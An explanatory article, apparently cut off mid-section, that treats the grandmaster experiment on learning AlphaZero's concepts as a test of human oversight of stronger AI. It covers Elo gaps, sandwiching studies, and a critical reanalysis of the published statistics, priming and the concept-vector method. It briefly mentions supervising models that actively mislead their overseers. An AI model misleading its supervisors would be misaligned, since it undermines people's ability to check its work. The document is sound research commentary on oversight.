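# Grandmaster learning gains as a measure of human oversight of chess engines

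## Chess engines, puzzles and the problem of supervising a stronger player

A chess engine is a computer program that evaluates chess positions and picks moves. In 1997 the engine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and engines have kept improving since. Professional players now prepare with engines. A player enters a position, looks at the engine's move and the continuation it calculates, and tries to work out why the move is good.

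Players also train on puzzles, which are positions where the student has to find the solution, usually one best move. Coaches group puzzles by theme, such as a type of sacrifice, so that a student who has solved enough of them starts to spot the theme elsewhere. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which four top grandmasters studied puzzles with solutions from the engine AlphaZero, and then found more of AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen.

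That result is relevant to AI safety because people who can learn from a stronger system may also be able to supervise it. The learning alone doesn't show that they can, since a player can learn to copy a strong engine very well and still have no idea when it is wrong.

### Elo ratings and the size of the gap

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If one player stands $D$ points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

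$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A player rated 75 points above an opponent should score about 61 points from 100 games. Dividing 75 by 400 gives 0.1875, ten to the power of minus 0.1875 is about 0.65, and one divided by 1.65 is about 0.61. The player could reach 61 points with 61 wins and 39 losses, or with 22 wins and 78 draws.

Schut and colleagues used two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart, and a footnote in their preprint gives the expected score as 0.68. This looks like a slip, because a score of 0.68 requires a gap of about 131 points. If the 75-point figure is right, the two versions were closer in strength than the footnote implies.

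A rating gap of about 75 points is familiar among top human players. Before the 2026 world championship match, the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, was rated 72 points above the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026). For their fourteen games, the formula gives an expected score of about 8.4 to 5.6 in Sindarov's favor. Magnus Carlsen led his opponents by 74, 81 and 95 points before three of his title matches. He had the 81-point lead against Sergey Karjakin in 2016 and needed a tiebreak to win.

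The gap to the engines is much larger. Carlsen led the December 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2804 points, and Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026) notes that he was the only player above 2800. A copy of the May 2026 blitz list for ordinary chess from CCRL (2026), a group of testers who play engines against one another, gives the engine Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3792. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in every 300 games against Stockfish.

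Human and engine ratings don't quite belong to one scale. The engines on CCRL's lists earn their ratings against other engines, and the general level of a list depends on which engines are on it and where its compilers set the zero. In February 2026, Stockfish 18 was rated 4103 on CCRL's list for Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the back rank. In July, the tester Graham Banks posted a rating for it of 3827, which is 276 points lower, on the list for Chess324, another shuffled variant (Banks, in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*). So "about a thousand points above the best human" is a rough figure, but the engine is undoubtedly stronger. Even if the true gap were only 500 points, the formula would predict that the human would score about five points in a hundred games.

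### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Programmers of older engines chose features of a position, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and gave each a weight. The engine then searched an enormous number of continuations and scored the position at the end of each by adding up the weighted features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It consists of a neural network and a search procedure, and it learned by playing against itself.

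The network takes in a position $s$ and puts out two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, $v$ is an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Both $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ are initial estimates. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) call $\mathbf{p}$ the "prior" because the search then revises it, and they point out that the move with the highest probability in $\mathbf{p}$ is not necessarily the one AlphaZero plays.

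AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation steps forward move by move, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that did well in earlier simulations, and moves that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates its value, and that estimate updates the average for every move on the path. At the end, AlphaZero counts how often the search visited each move from the current position, and it is more likely to play the moves with more visits.

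Suppose the network gives an odd-looking knight retreat a probability of 5 per cent. Most of the early simulations won't try it. If the few that try it return good values, later simulations will try it more often. The retreat can then finish with most of the visits and become AlphaZero's choice, despite its low initial probability.

Training ties the two parts together. The network begins with random parameters, so the first games are more or less random chess. AlphaZero plays both sides, using the search for every move, until the game ends with a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts $\theta$ to make this quantity smaller:

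$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the network misjudges the result. The second shrinks as the network's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ approach $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities from the search. The last discourages large parameters, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly. The network thus learns to predict what the search found, and the next search starts from better predictions. In positions like the one above, the network will give the knight retreat an initial probability of more than 5 per cent.

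Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. AlphaZero overtook the Stockfish of the day after about four hours. In a 100-game match at a minute per move, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64 points corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

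That last comparison matters for anyone who hopes to learn from the engine. No person will ever examine 70 million positions per second, but grandmasters already pick out the few continuations that deserve attention, and they might get better at it. Schut and colleagues make a similar distinction. A machine may outplay people because it has more computing power, because it reasons in new ways from familiar knowledge, or because it has knowledge that people lack. They set out to teach only what does not depend on computing power.

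AlphaZero outputs move probabilities, an estimated result and a tree of continuations, but no explanation in words. A student who wants to know why a knight retreated has to work out the reason from the moves.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Developers of language models rely heavily on human judgement. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. Scalable oversight refers to methods people could use to supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task. According to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), such supervision will very likely involve getting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models.

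It is hard to find out whether any such method works. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this difficulty to the definition of the problem, which covers tasks on which people struggle to judge performance. The survey also raises the question of what overseers should do when a system appears to them to be misbehaving. Chess players face a mild form of this problem, because a brilliant move they don't understand can look exactly like a blunder.

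Sandwiching is a way to study the problem while experts can still mark the answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran an early version the following year. Researchers choose a task at which a model does better than typical people but worse than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any method that doesn't rely on the specialists or their writings. At the end, the specialists grade the outcome, so the researchers can check whether the non-experts' confidence was justified.

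Bowman and colleagues gave their participants a chat assistant that often made mistakes, and two sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialised exams, and the other concerned stories of about 5,000 words, too long to read in full within the five-minute limit. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results of this small trial rest on four people per task, because the researchers excluded one participant from each group of five for doing too well without help. They also used stored answer keys in place of live experts.

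Still, participants who simply copied the assistant would have matched its score. To score 10 points higher, they had to reject some of its wrong answers or question it until it gave better ones.

### Why chess attracts this work

Bowman and colleagues created an artificial gap between supervisor and model by excluding experts and limiting participants' time. In chess the gap already exists, because engines outplay even the strongest human players, who can serve as the non-experts without any such restrictions.

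The journal version of the grandmaster study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), lists other advantages of using chess. People have built up chess knowledge over a long period, so researchers have a fair idea of what humans already know. Elo ratings measure playing strength. Chess ideas are also easier to evaluate than ideas at the frontier of science or medicine.

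Human oversight is easier to measure in chess because chess comes close to having an answer key. The key is perfect for positions with up to seven pieces, kings included. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build endgame tablebases, which record the correct result for every such position. Nobody can do this for the whole game, which has around $10^{47}$ possible positions by the estimate in *Learning to Play* (2026). For positions with more pieces, the best available check is a strong engine with plenty of time, preferably alongside a second engine of a different design. This check can make mistakes, but it will catch most of the errors in recommendations from a brief search or a weaker engine. In a sandwiching experiment with grandmasters, a tablebase or a long engine analysis could therefore serve as the expert.

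Chess is also a relatively easy test of human oversight. Every game ends in an undisputed win, draw or loss. AlphaZero's training rewarded good results and did not reward misleading a student, whereas Bowman and colleagues want methods that work even on models that actively mislead people. Grandmasters' success in judging an engine's ideas would not show that people can judge a stronger system in a field where results are less clear, but failure even in chess would be a bad sign for oversight in such fields.

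### Deferring, absorbing and checking

In an invented example, a grandmaster has the white pieces in a training position. Her knight is well placed in the center, her attack on the black king looks promising, and almost any strong player would keep attacking. The engine recommends retreating the knight instead. This is a quiet move, meaning it captures nothing, gives no check and makes no immediate threat.

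The continuation below shows why the retreat is sound. Black has an undefended pawn on the far side of the board. The knight can attack it in one more move from its new square, while Black's defenders, crowded around their king, need three moves to protect it.

Now suppose the position is the same except that Black has a bishop that can protect the pawn in one move. The retreat is now a mistake, because White has given up the attack for nothing. Suppose the engine recommends the retreat anyway, perhaps because it had too little time to search.

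The grandmaster may *defer*, accepting the retreat because the engine chose it. She will then be right in the first position but wrong in the second. If she faces a new position with the engine switched off, she will play no better than before, because she has no recommendation to accept.

Or she may have *absorbed* the idea. After a few dozen examples, she has a feel for retreating the knight when the attack is stalling and there is a loose pawn on the other wing. She now finds such retreats without the engine, but she has no sense of when the engine is wrong. The position with the bishop feels the same to her as the one without it, so she agrees with the engine's mistake or even makes it unprompted.

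*Checking* means telling an engine's sound recommendations from its unsound ones without simply trusting the engine. In the first position, she counts the moves each side needs and accepts the retreat. In the second, she sees the bishop, rejects the move, and can show the reply that refutes it. She doesn't have to explain her reasons elegantly, but they must be about the board. Distrusting every move that looks strange is not enough, because she would then reject the good retreat along with the bad one.

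| | New position, engine's sound move hidden | Engine recommends a sound move | Engine recommends an unsound move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring | No better than before | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Absorbing | Finds the move more often | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Checking | May or may not find it | Accepts it | Rejects it and can show why |

Real players will mix all of these, and a grandmaster who has absorbed a pattern will usually calculate as well. The table entry is "may or may not" because judging a move and thinking of it are separate skills. A player could become quite good at recognizing bad retreats and still overlook good ones when nobody suggests them. A puzzle test would not detect that she had learned to check moves.

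The opposite error is easier to make. Suppose a researcher gives players one set of puzzles, teaches them, gives them a new set, and reports the rise in the share they solve as a learning gain. If every solution is a correct engine move, the test covers only the first column of the table. A gain is evidence against pure deferring, since the players had no recommendation to follow. But absorbing and checking can produce the same scores, however many puzzles of this kind are added. To tell them apart, the researcher has to include positions in which the engine's move is bad.

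## The AlphaZero teaching experiment and its results

The grandmaster experiment used a test of this kind and always counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. All four players did better on the second set of puzzles. The improvement was probably more than luck, though the published statistics make this look more certain than it is. The experiment also had no control group, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the particular concepts the players had studied.

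### The players

Schut and colleagues name the players in their preprint. They are Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik is a former world champion, Hou a former women's world champion, and Vachier-Lagrave a former champion at blitz, a fast form of the game. Gukesh became world champion in December 2024, after the preprint came out. The journal version places all four in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. It lists their scores under numbers instead of names, so readers can't tell whose score was whose.

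Schut and colleagues wanted players this strong because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human chess knowledge could learn ideas beyond it. Most of the experiment's weaknesses arise because there are few such players and they have little time to spare.

### One of the puzzles

Each puzzle was a position that exemplified one of AlphaZero's concepts. The researchers had already filtered out concepts that seemed unteachable or already familiar to people. In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop on move 9. The grandmaster who faced it chose e3, which develops the bishop and helps control the center. AlphaZero moves it further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black can attack the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. White has reached the position the grandmaster was aiming for, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

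A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, even though players usually count a queen as 9 points and the other two pieces as 6 together. The trade leaves White better if that pawn is on h6, because Black's king is then vulnerable, but lost if the pawn is still on h7.

Provoking a weak pawn move is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The hard part is seeing on move 9 that this pawn move will justify a queen sacrifice on move 13. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four new ones afterwards.

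### Two tests with an hour of teaching between them

The players worked at home. They had two hours for each of the two tests and one hour for the teaching between them, according to the preprint by Schut and colleagues.

In phase 1, three of the players received 12 puzzles covering three concepts, and the fourth received 16 covering four, with four puzzles per concept. For each puzzle, they gave the move they would play and described their thinking in their own words. They had an average of ten minutes per puzzle, or seven and a half for the player with 16.

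In phase 2, the players saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, describes these as a main line and a few relevant side variations. The solutions contained no explanation in words. Schut and colleagues regarded this as the simplest way of teaching, and it avoided the risk of generating bad explanations. The players had four to five minutes for each solution. They couldn't play their own move against AlphaZero to see its reply, although the researchers suggest adding this in future work.

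In phase 3, the players solved new puzzles on the same concepts, again without help. The learning gain is the share of correct answers in phase 3 minus the share in phase 1.

Schut and colleagues write that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the phase 1 puzzles twice because the players saw them again in phase 2. A player with three concepts saw 24 different positions, 12 in the first test and 12 in the second. The player with four concepts saw 32.

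The players were never told which puzzles belonged together. In phase 2, a grandmaster saw a dozen positions and their solutions, with no indication that they formed three groups of four. This made learning harder than in ordinary puzzle training, where a coach usually announces the theme. It also meant that players in phase 3 couldn't raise their scores simply by reading a label and recalling the type of move that went with it.

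The researchers randomly assigned each concept's puzzles to phase 1 or phase 3, so they couldn't have chosen harder ones for phase 1, even unintentionally. But they gave every player a different set of concepts, because they wanted to test as many as possible and couldn't know in advance which ones people could learn. As a result, only one person attempted each concept. If a player failed to improve on one, the concept may be hard to learn, that player may have found it hard, or the phase 3 puzzles may have been more difficult.

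### The scores

The table below shows how many puzzles each player solved, according to the journal version by Schut and colleagues. The percentages, recalculated gains and bottom row are based on those counts.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Gain in points, recalculated | Gain in points, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 | 25 |
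| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 | 6 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 22 | not given |

Together the players solved a quarter of the puzzles before the teaching and almost half afterwards. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

The discrepancy in the published gain for Grandmaster 3 is due to rounding. Grandmaster 4's published gain is 6 points, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a rise of 9. In the preprint, this player goes from 38 to 44 per cent, and 44 per cent is 7 of 16. The researchers probably dropped one puzzle from the second test before journal publication and didn't update the percentage. Correcting it would be slightly in their favor.

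The four players' scores were much closer together after the teaching, ranging from 42 to 58 per cent, compared with 0 to 38 per cent before it. A player's gain therefore depended mostly on their starting score. Grandmaster 1, who started at zero, accounted for 5 of the 11 additional puzzles solved. The other three players went from 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, or from 33 to 49 per cent.

Grandmaster 1 scored zero on the first test, and a score of zero can only rise or stay the same, so some of the gain may reflect bad luck on that test, though probably not all of it. If this player would have solved the same five of the 24 puzzles with or without teaching, the chance that a random split would put all five in the second test is about 2 per cent. That is quite strong evidence for one player, but it is somewhat weaker because this is the most striking of the four results.

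### How sure the rise is

Schut and colleagues report that the players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the teaching, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the result statistically significant. The average is right, since a total gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85 per concept, but the standard error does not fit the other published numbers. The calculations below use the counts in the journal article and are not the researchers' own.

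A standard error estimates how much an average would vary if one repeated the study with other concepts of the same sort. For $n$ concepts whose changes have a standard deviation of $s$, it is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 13 concepts, a standard error of 0.12 requires a standard deviation of about 0.43 puzzles, so the change in score would have to be nearly the same for every concept. But the scores fell on two concepts, stayed level on three and rose on eight. Because a player solves a whole number of puzzles, each fall was at least one puzzle, and the eight rises must add up to at least 13 to give a total gain of 11.

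The most even arrangement is two changes of −1, three of 0, three of +1 and five of +2. Its standard deviation is 1.14 and its standard error is 0.32. Any other arrangement gives a larger standard error. The printed figure may be the square of the standard error, included by mistake, since the square of 0.35 is about 0.12, but this is a guess.

The correction matters because the published figures put the average gain seven standard errors above zero, which would all but rule out chance. With the corrected standard error of 0.32, the gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero. A *t*-test, the usual test for an average from a small sample, then gives a p-value of about 0.02. If teaching had no effect, a change at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in fifty.

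That is the most favorable case. The p-value would be just above 0.05, the conventional limit for calling a result significant, if one of the two falls was two puzzles, one of the eight rises was three, and the other changes were as even as possible.

A sign test avoids the problem by ignoring the size of the changes. It drops the three concepts with no change and compares the rest with coin tosses. Ten tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 in 11 per cent of cases. The test needs fewer assumptions, but it treats a rise of one puzzle and a rise of three alike, so it will miss some real effects.

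Both tests treat the 13 concepts as 13 separate pieces of evidence, yet they come from only four people. A player who was tired during the first test would have done worse on three or four concepts at once. Treating each player's percentage gain as a single result accounts for this, and gives an average gain of 23 points with a p-value of 0.045. If Grandmaster 4's second total should include one more unsolved puzzle, making the score 7 of 16 as in the preprint, the p-value rises to 0.058, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

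The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. The p-value for this difference is about 0.02, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is roughly 4 to 40 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the puzzle results are independent, so the interval is too narrow if results for the same player or concept are positively correlated. Without Grandmaster 1, the p-value is about 0.14.

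A real improvement is still the more likely explanation. All four players scored higher, and by most of the statistical tests, chance alone would produce such a result a few per cent of the time. But the improvement could be anywhere from trivial to very large. On their group's website, Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept. In the journal, they add that drawing statistical conclusions would take a larger study.

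### Uneven puzzles and practice

The players may also have improved for reasons unrelated to AlphaZero's concepts. Schut and colleagues mention differences in puzzle difficulty and in how teachable the concepts were, as well as outside factors such as overthinking.

Each test has only four puzzles per concept, so difficulty can vary a lot between tests. If a player can solve four of a concept's eight puzzles and would never solve the other four, whatever the teaching, a random split puts two solvable puzzles in each test about half the time. About one time in four, the second test gets three or four of the solvable puzzles, and the player appears to improve by at least two puzzles without learning anything. An apparent decline of that size is equally likely. The results are therefore very weak evidence that any particular concept was learnable, and the rise from none to two on the bishop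 concept could easily be due to chance.

Across 13 concepts, these chance differences tend to cancel out, and the p-values above already account for them. Random allocation does not control for anything that changes between the first test and the second, because every player took the tests in the same order.

Practice may explain some of the improvement. By phase 3, the players had already spent two hours on positions of an unusual kind and another hour on the answers. General puzzle practice probably explains little, because professionals have solved puzzles since childhood, but practice at these particular puzzles could matter more. At the start of phase 1, a player doesn't know whether the answer will be a forced win, a defensive resource or a small improvement in the position of a piece. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, the player has a good idea of what kind of answer to expect.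 A comparison group that took both tests with no teaching in between would have shown how much the first test contributed, but the experiment didn't have one.

Overthinking after the teaching would bias the result in the other direction. A player who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may reject a good natural move because it looks too simple, and the second score would then understate what the player had learned. But the same suspicion of natural moves could also have raised scores on other puzzles, since it would help wherever the natural move is wrong.

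### Learning to look for odd moves

Schut and colleagues call this possibility priming. The teaching may have prompted the players to search for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, without improving their grasp of the concepts they had studied. The researchers say it is unclear how much priming influenced the players. They think top players are less susceptible than weaker ones because top players routinely search for non-obvious ideas.

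Psychologists have studied a closely related problem, the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) trace it to a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out amounts of water using three jugs. For example, they could get 100 units from jugs holding 21, 127 and 3 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After solving several problems by one method, the volunteers were given a similar-looking problem that needed another. Many said it had no solution, although people who hadn't seen the earlier problems solved it easily (*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*).

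The effect also occurs in strong chess players. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave players positions with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and their performance fell to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. On a bell curve, that is the gap between an average player and the best of about 700.

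Bilalić and McLeod explain that when the researchers changed the position so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, the experts found the shorter one. Their earlier failures therefore came from the presence of the familiar checkmate rather than the difficulty of the shorter one.

AlphaZero's puzzles often contain a natural move that strong players like, such as putting the bishop on e3, and a better move that looks odd. In another published example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. A grandmaster who misses this because the attack is so attractive could improve a lot just by learning that attractive moves tend to be wrong in this test, without learning anything about the concept.

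Research on chess experts also gives the researchers' reply some support. Bilalić and colleagues found that stronger players were less prone to the effect, and the four grandmasters were among the strongest players in the world. A warning to look elsewhere may also do less than expected. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes how expert players' eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that fitted their first idea, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. If a general suspicion of natural moves doesn't redirect a player's attention, it won't raise the score much, and a specific idea of what to look for might help more.

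The effect also depends on how bad the familiar move is. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* reports that experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. When it was good but not the best, those who chose it kept looking at it throughout the trial. Many of AlphaZero's puzzles are probably of the second kind. Bishop to e3 is a respectable move, and the warning that a better one exists came from the hour of teaching, not from anything on the board.

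The researchers' reply is reasonable but doesn't rule out priming. These players may look for non-obvious moves more than other people do, but before the teaching they missed three quarters of the puzzles, and Grandmaster 1 missed all of them. Priming could therefore still have helped a lot. It would have helped on any puzzle with an odd solution, whereas learning a concept should help mainly on puzzles for that concept. Phase 3 tested only concepts the player had just studied, so either priming or learning could explain the rise in scores.

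The researchers compared training a neural network on a concept with training one on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions.

### What a puzzle score measures

An Elo rating comes from whole games, so it reflects how well a player finds good moves, avoids bad ones, manages the clock and recovers from poor positions. A puzzle score depends on a few moves in positions that someone else has selected. The grandmasters' rise of 22 percentage points therefore can't be converted into a gain in Elo points. Positions like those in the puzzles may be so rare in real games that finding twice as many of the right moves would hardly affect a player's results.

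A short puzzle test also measures an individual rather poorly. If a player has a one in three chance of solving each puzzle and takes two 12-puzzle tests without learning anything in between, the second score will be higher by two or more about a quarter of the time, and by three or more about one time in seven. Grandmaster 2 gained three puzzles, Grandmaster 3 gained two, and Grandmaster 4 gained one, so their individual results are compatible with no learning.

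More puzzles would make it easier to detect improvement in a single player, but they would take a lot of the grandmasters' time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 47 per cent in one player, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 70 puzzles in each test. At ten minutes per puzzle, each test would take almost 12 hours. Combining several players' results is more practical and makes the overall rise fairly credible here, but it doesn't show which players learned something.

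*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* casts doubt on how much the grandmasters learned about the concepts, and uses the bishop puzzle to explain why. People often know an idea and notice it in a position, but don't play it because they overlook a critical move in the variations. Weighing several ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them. On this view, the grandmasters may have missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, rather than because they lacked its concepts.

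The bishop puzzle fits this description well. Any grandmaster knows that a bishop can provoke a pawn move and then retreat, but to prefer that plan to the direct move, the player has to see the queen sacrifice several moves later and judge the position that follows. A player who considers the move to g5 but sees no purpose in it will get the puzzle wrong, as will a player who never considers it.

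This objection explains the low scores before the teaching better than it explains the rise. Grandmasters don't get noticeably better at calculating in an hour, but they can change which moves they calculate. A player who now spends three minutes on a quiet bishop move, instead of ten seconds, is more likely to find its point. AlphaZero came to choose the unlikely knight retreat in much the same way.

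A shift of attention like this could come from learning a concept, if the player recognises the kind of position in which the quiet move works. It could equally come from priming, if the player now gives every quiet move more time. Telling the two apart would require knowing which moves the players considered and rejected in both tests, but the answer sheet records only the move they chose.

### Repeating the experiment

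Other researchers could repeat parts of this work fairly easily. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles they used with the grandmasters. They haven't released AlphaZero's code or games, which are proprietary. They also withhold each player's solutions for privacy reasons. Outsiders therefore can't recompute the standard error from the scores on each concept, or extract new concepts from the same engine. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, still competes at the highest level of computer chess and would be a natural substitute for it.

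A larger study would probably have to include weaker players, since few others are as strong as these four. The researchers warn that weaker players may need to be taught with something other than puzzles and solutions. They also suspect that players would gain deeper insights with unlimited time than they did on the fixed schedule. Either change would make the new study less of a replication, because a different result could come from the teaching, the time or the players.

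The published puzzles allow a simpler check. Strong players who haven't seen AlphaZero's solutions could attempt the puzzles from both tests in a random order. If they also solved more of the phase 3 puzzles, those puzzles were easier, and part of the grandmasters' 22-point gain came from chance in how the puzzles were divided between the tests.

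## How the taught concepts were selected, and what that does to the result

Schut and colleagues extracted many candidate concepts from AlphaZero and removed more than 98 per cent of them, partly by testing whether another neural network could learn them. The puzzles that the grandmasters studied came from the concepts that remained. This filtering made sense in a search for new ideas worth teaching, but it means that the learning gain measures how people did with concepts that had already passed a learning test.

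### Positions on which two versions disagree

The search began with AlphaZero's own games. Schut and colleagues report in their preprint that they compared AlphaZero with a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved earlier in training, at step 512,000. The checkpoint was 75 Elo points weaker. They kept only positions in which the two networks gave their highest probability to different moves, which left 3,974 positions from 1,308 games, or about three per game.

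If the weaker version already prefers the same move, it presumably has the knowledge the move requires. A disagreement suggests that AlphaZero learned something late in training, and there is some reason to expect that what it learns late is harder. McGrath and colleagues had Vladimir Kramnik compare versions from different stages of training. In his view, AlphaZero first learned what the pieces are worth, then improved at king safety, and later got better at telling which attacks would succeed.

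When the two versions disagree, the weaker one will sometimes have the better move, because the gap is only 75 points, and sometimes both moves will be equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave about 90 per cent of the probability to a knight move, and the other two gave over 85 per cent to a pawn move. Many players consider the two moves equally good. These were separate training runs, but a network's preference could also shift between equal moves within one run. Some of the 3,974 positions may therefore reflect an arbitrary preference and contain nothing to learn.

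### Turning a line of play into a vector

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations (16,384 of them in layer 19). A concept vector is a list of weights, one per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives the position a score, which is supposed to measure how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. The rejected lines had lower estimated values or fewer visits in the search. The researchers skipped pairs of lines with similar statistics, because the choice between them could have been arbitrary. They then looked for the smallest set of weights that scored the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every depth:

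$$\min \lVert v_{c,l}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v_{c,l}^{\top} z^{+}_{t,l} \;\geq\; v_{c,l}^{\top} z^{-}_{t,l,j} \quad \text{for all } t \leq T,\; j \leq \tilde{T}$$

Here $v_{c,l}$ is the vector for concept $c$ in layer $l$. The activations $z^{+}_{t,l}$ come from the position $t$ steps into the preferred line, where a step is one move by either side. The activations $z^{-}_{t,l,j}$ come from the position at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. $T$ is the length of the preferred line, and $\tilde{T}$ limits how late a rejected line may branch off. The researchers generally set $\tilde{T}$ to $T - 5$ so that the lines were deep enough to compare.

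The expression $\lVert v_{c,l}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimising it tends to make the vector sparse, meaning that most of its weights are exactly zero. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they use sparsity to leave out irrelevant information.

The printed formula can't be exactly what the researchers ran, because a vector of zeros solves it. That vector gives every position a score of zero, so the preferred line always scores at least as high as the alternative, and its sum of absolute values is the smallest possible. A common remedy is to require the preferred line to score higher by a minimum margin.

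For example, suppose the margin is 1, a layer has three activations, and the lines are two steps long. The first activation is 2 higher in the preferred line at both depths. The second is 1 higher at the first depth and 1 lower at the second. The third is equal in both lines at the first depth and 1 higher in the preferred line at the second. The best solution gives the first activation a weight of 0.5 and the others zero, so the preferred line scores exactly 1 higher at both depths.

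The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. This only changes the sign of every weight, so negating the vector for a plan to bring something about gives the vector for a plan to avoid it.

As written, the constraints used to find a vector come from one starting position. If the preferred line is ten steps long and rejected lines branch off at five points, there are at most 50 inequalities for 16,384 weights. A vector that fits can therefore almost always be found, whether or not the position contains an interesting idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some or many of their vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to a single position, and they used two filters to remove these.

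### Teaching a weaker network

The teachability filter tests whether a weaker network can learn a concept from examples. To find more examples, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search on other positions and kept those where the same vector again scored the preferred line at least as high as a rejected one at every depth. They randomly divided these positions, the concept's prototypes, into a training set and a test set.

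The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. To pick it, the researchers measured how often its top move matched that of the teacher, the fully trained network:

$$\text{overlap}(\pi_s,\pi_t)=\frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max \pi_s(x)=\arg\max \pi_t(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the move probabilities of the student and the teacher. The bracket is 1 if the same move has the highest probability under both and 0 otherwise, and the formula averages this over the test positions. The researchers chose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. The student could therefore play some chess, but its top move differed from the teacher's in more than four fifths of the test positions.

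Training then adjusted the student to reduce its distance from the teacher on the training prototypes:

$$\text{loss}(\pi_s)=\sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \text{KL}\big(\pi_t(x),\pi_s(x)\big)$$

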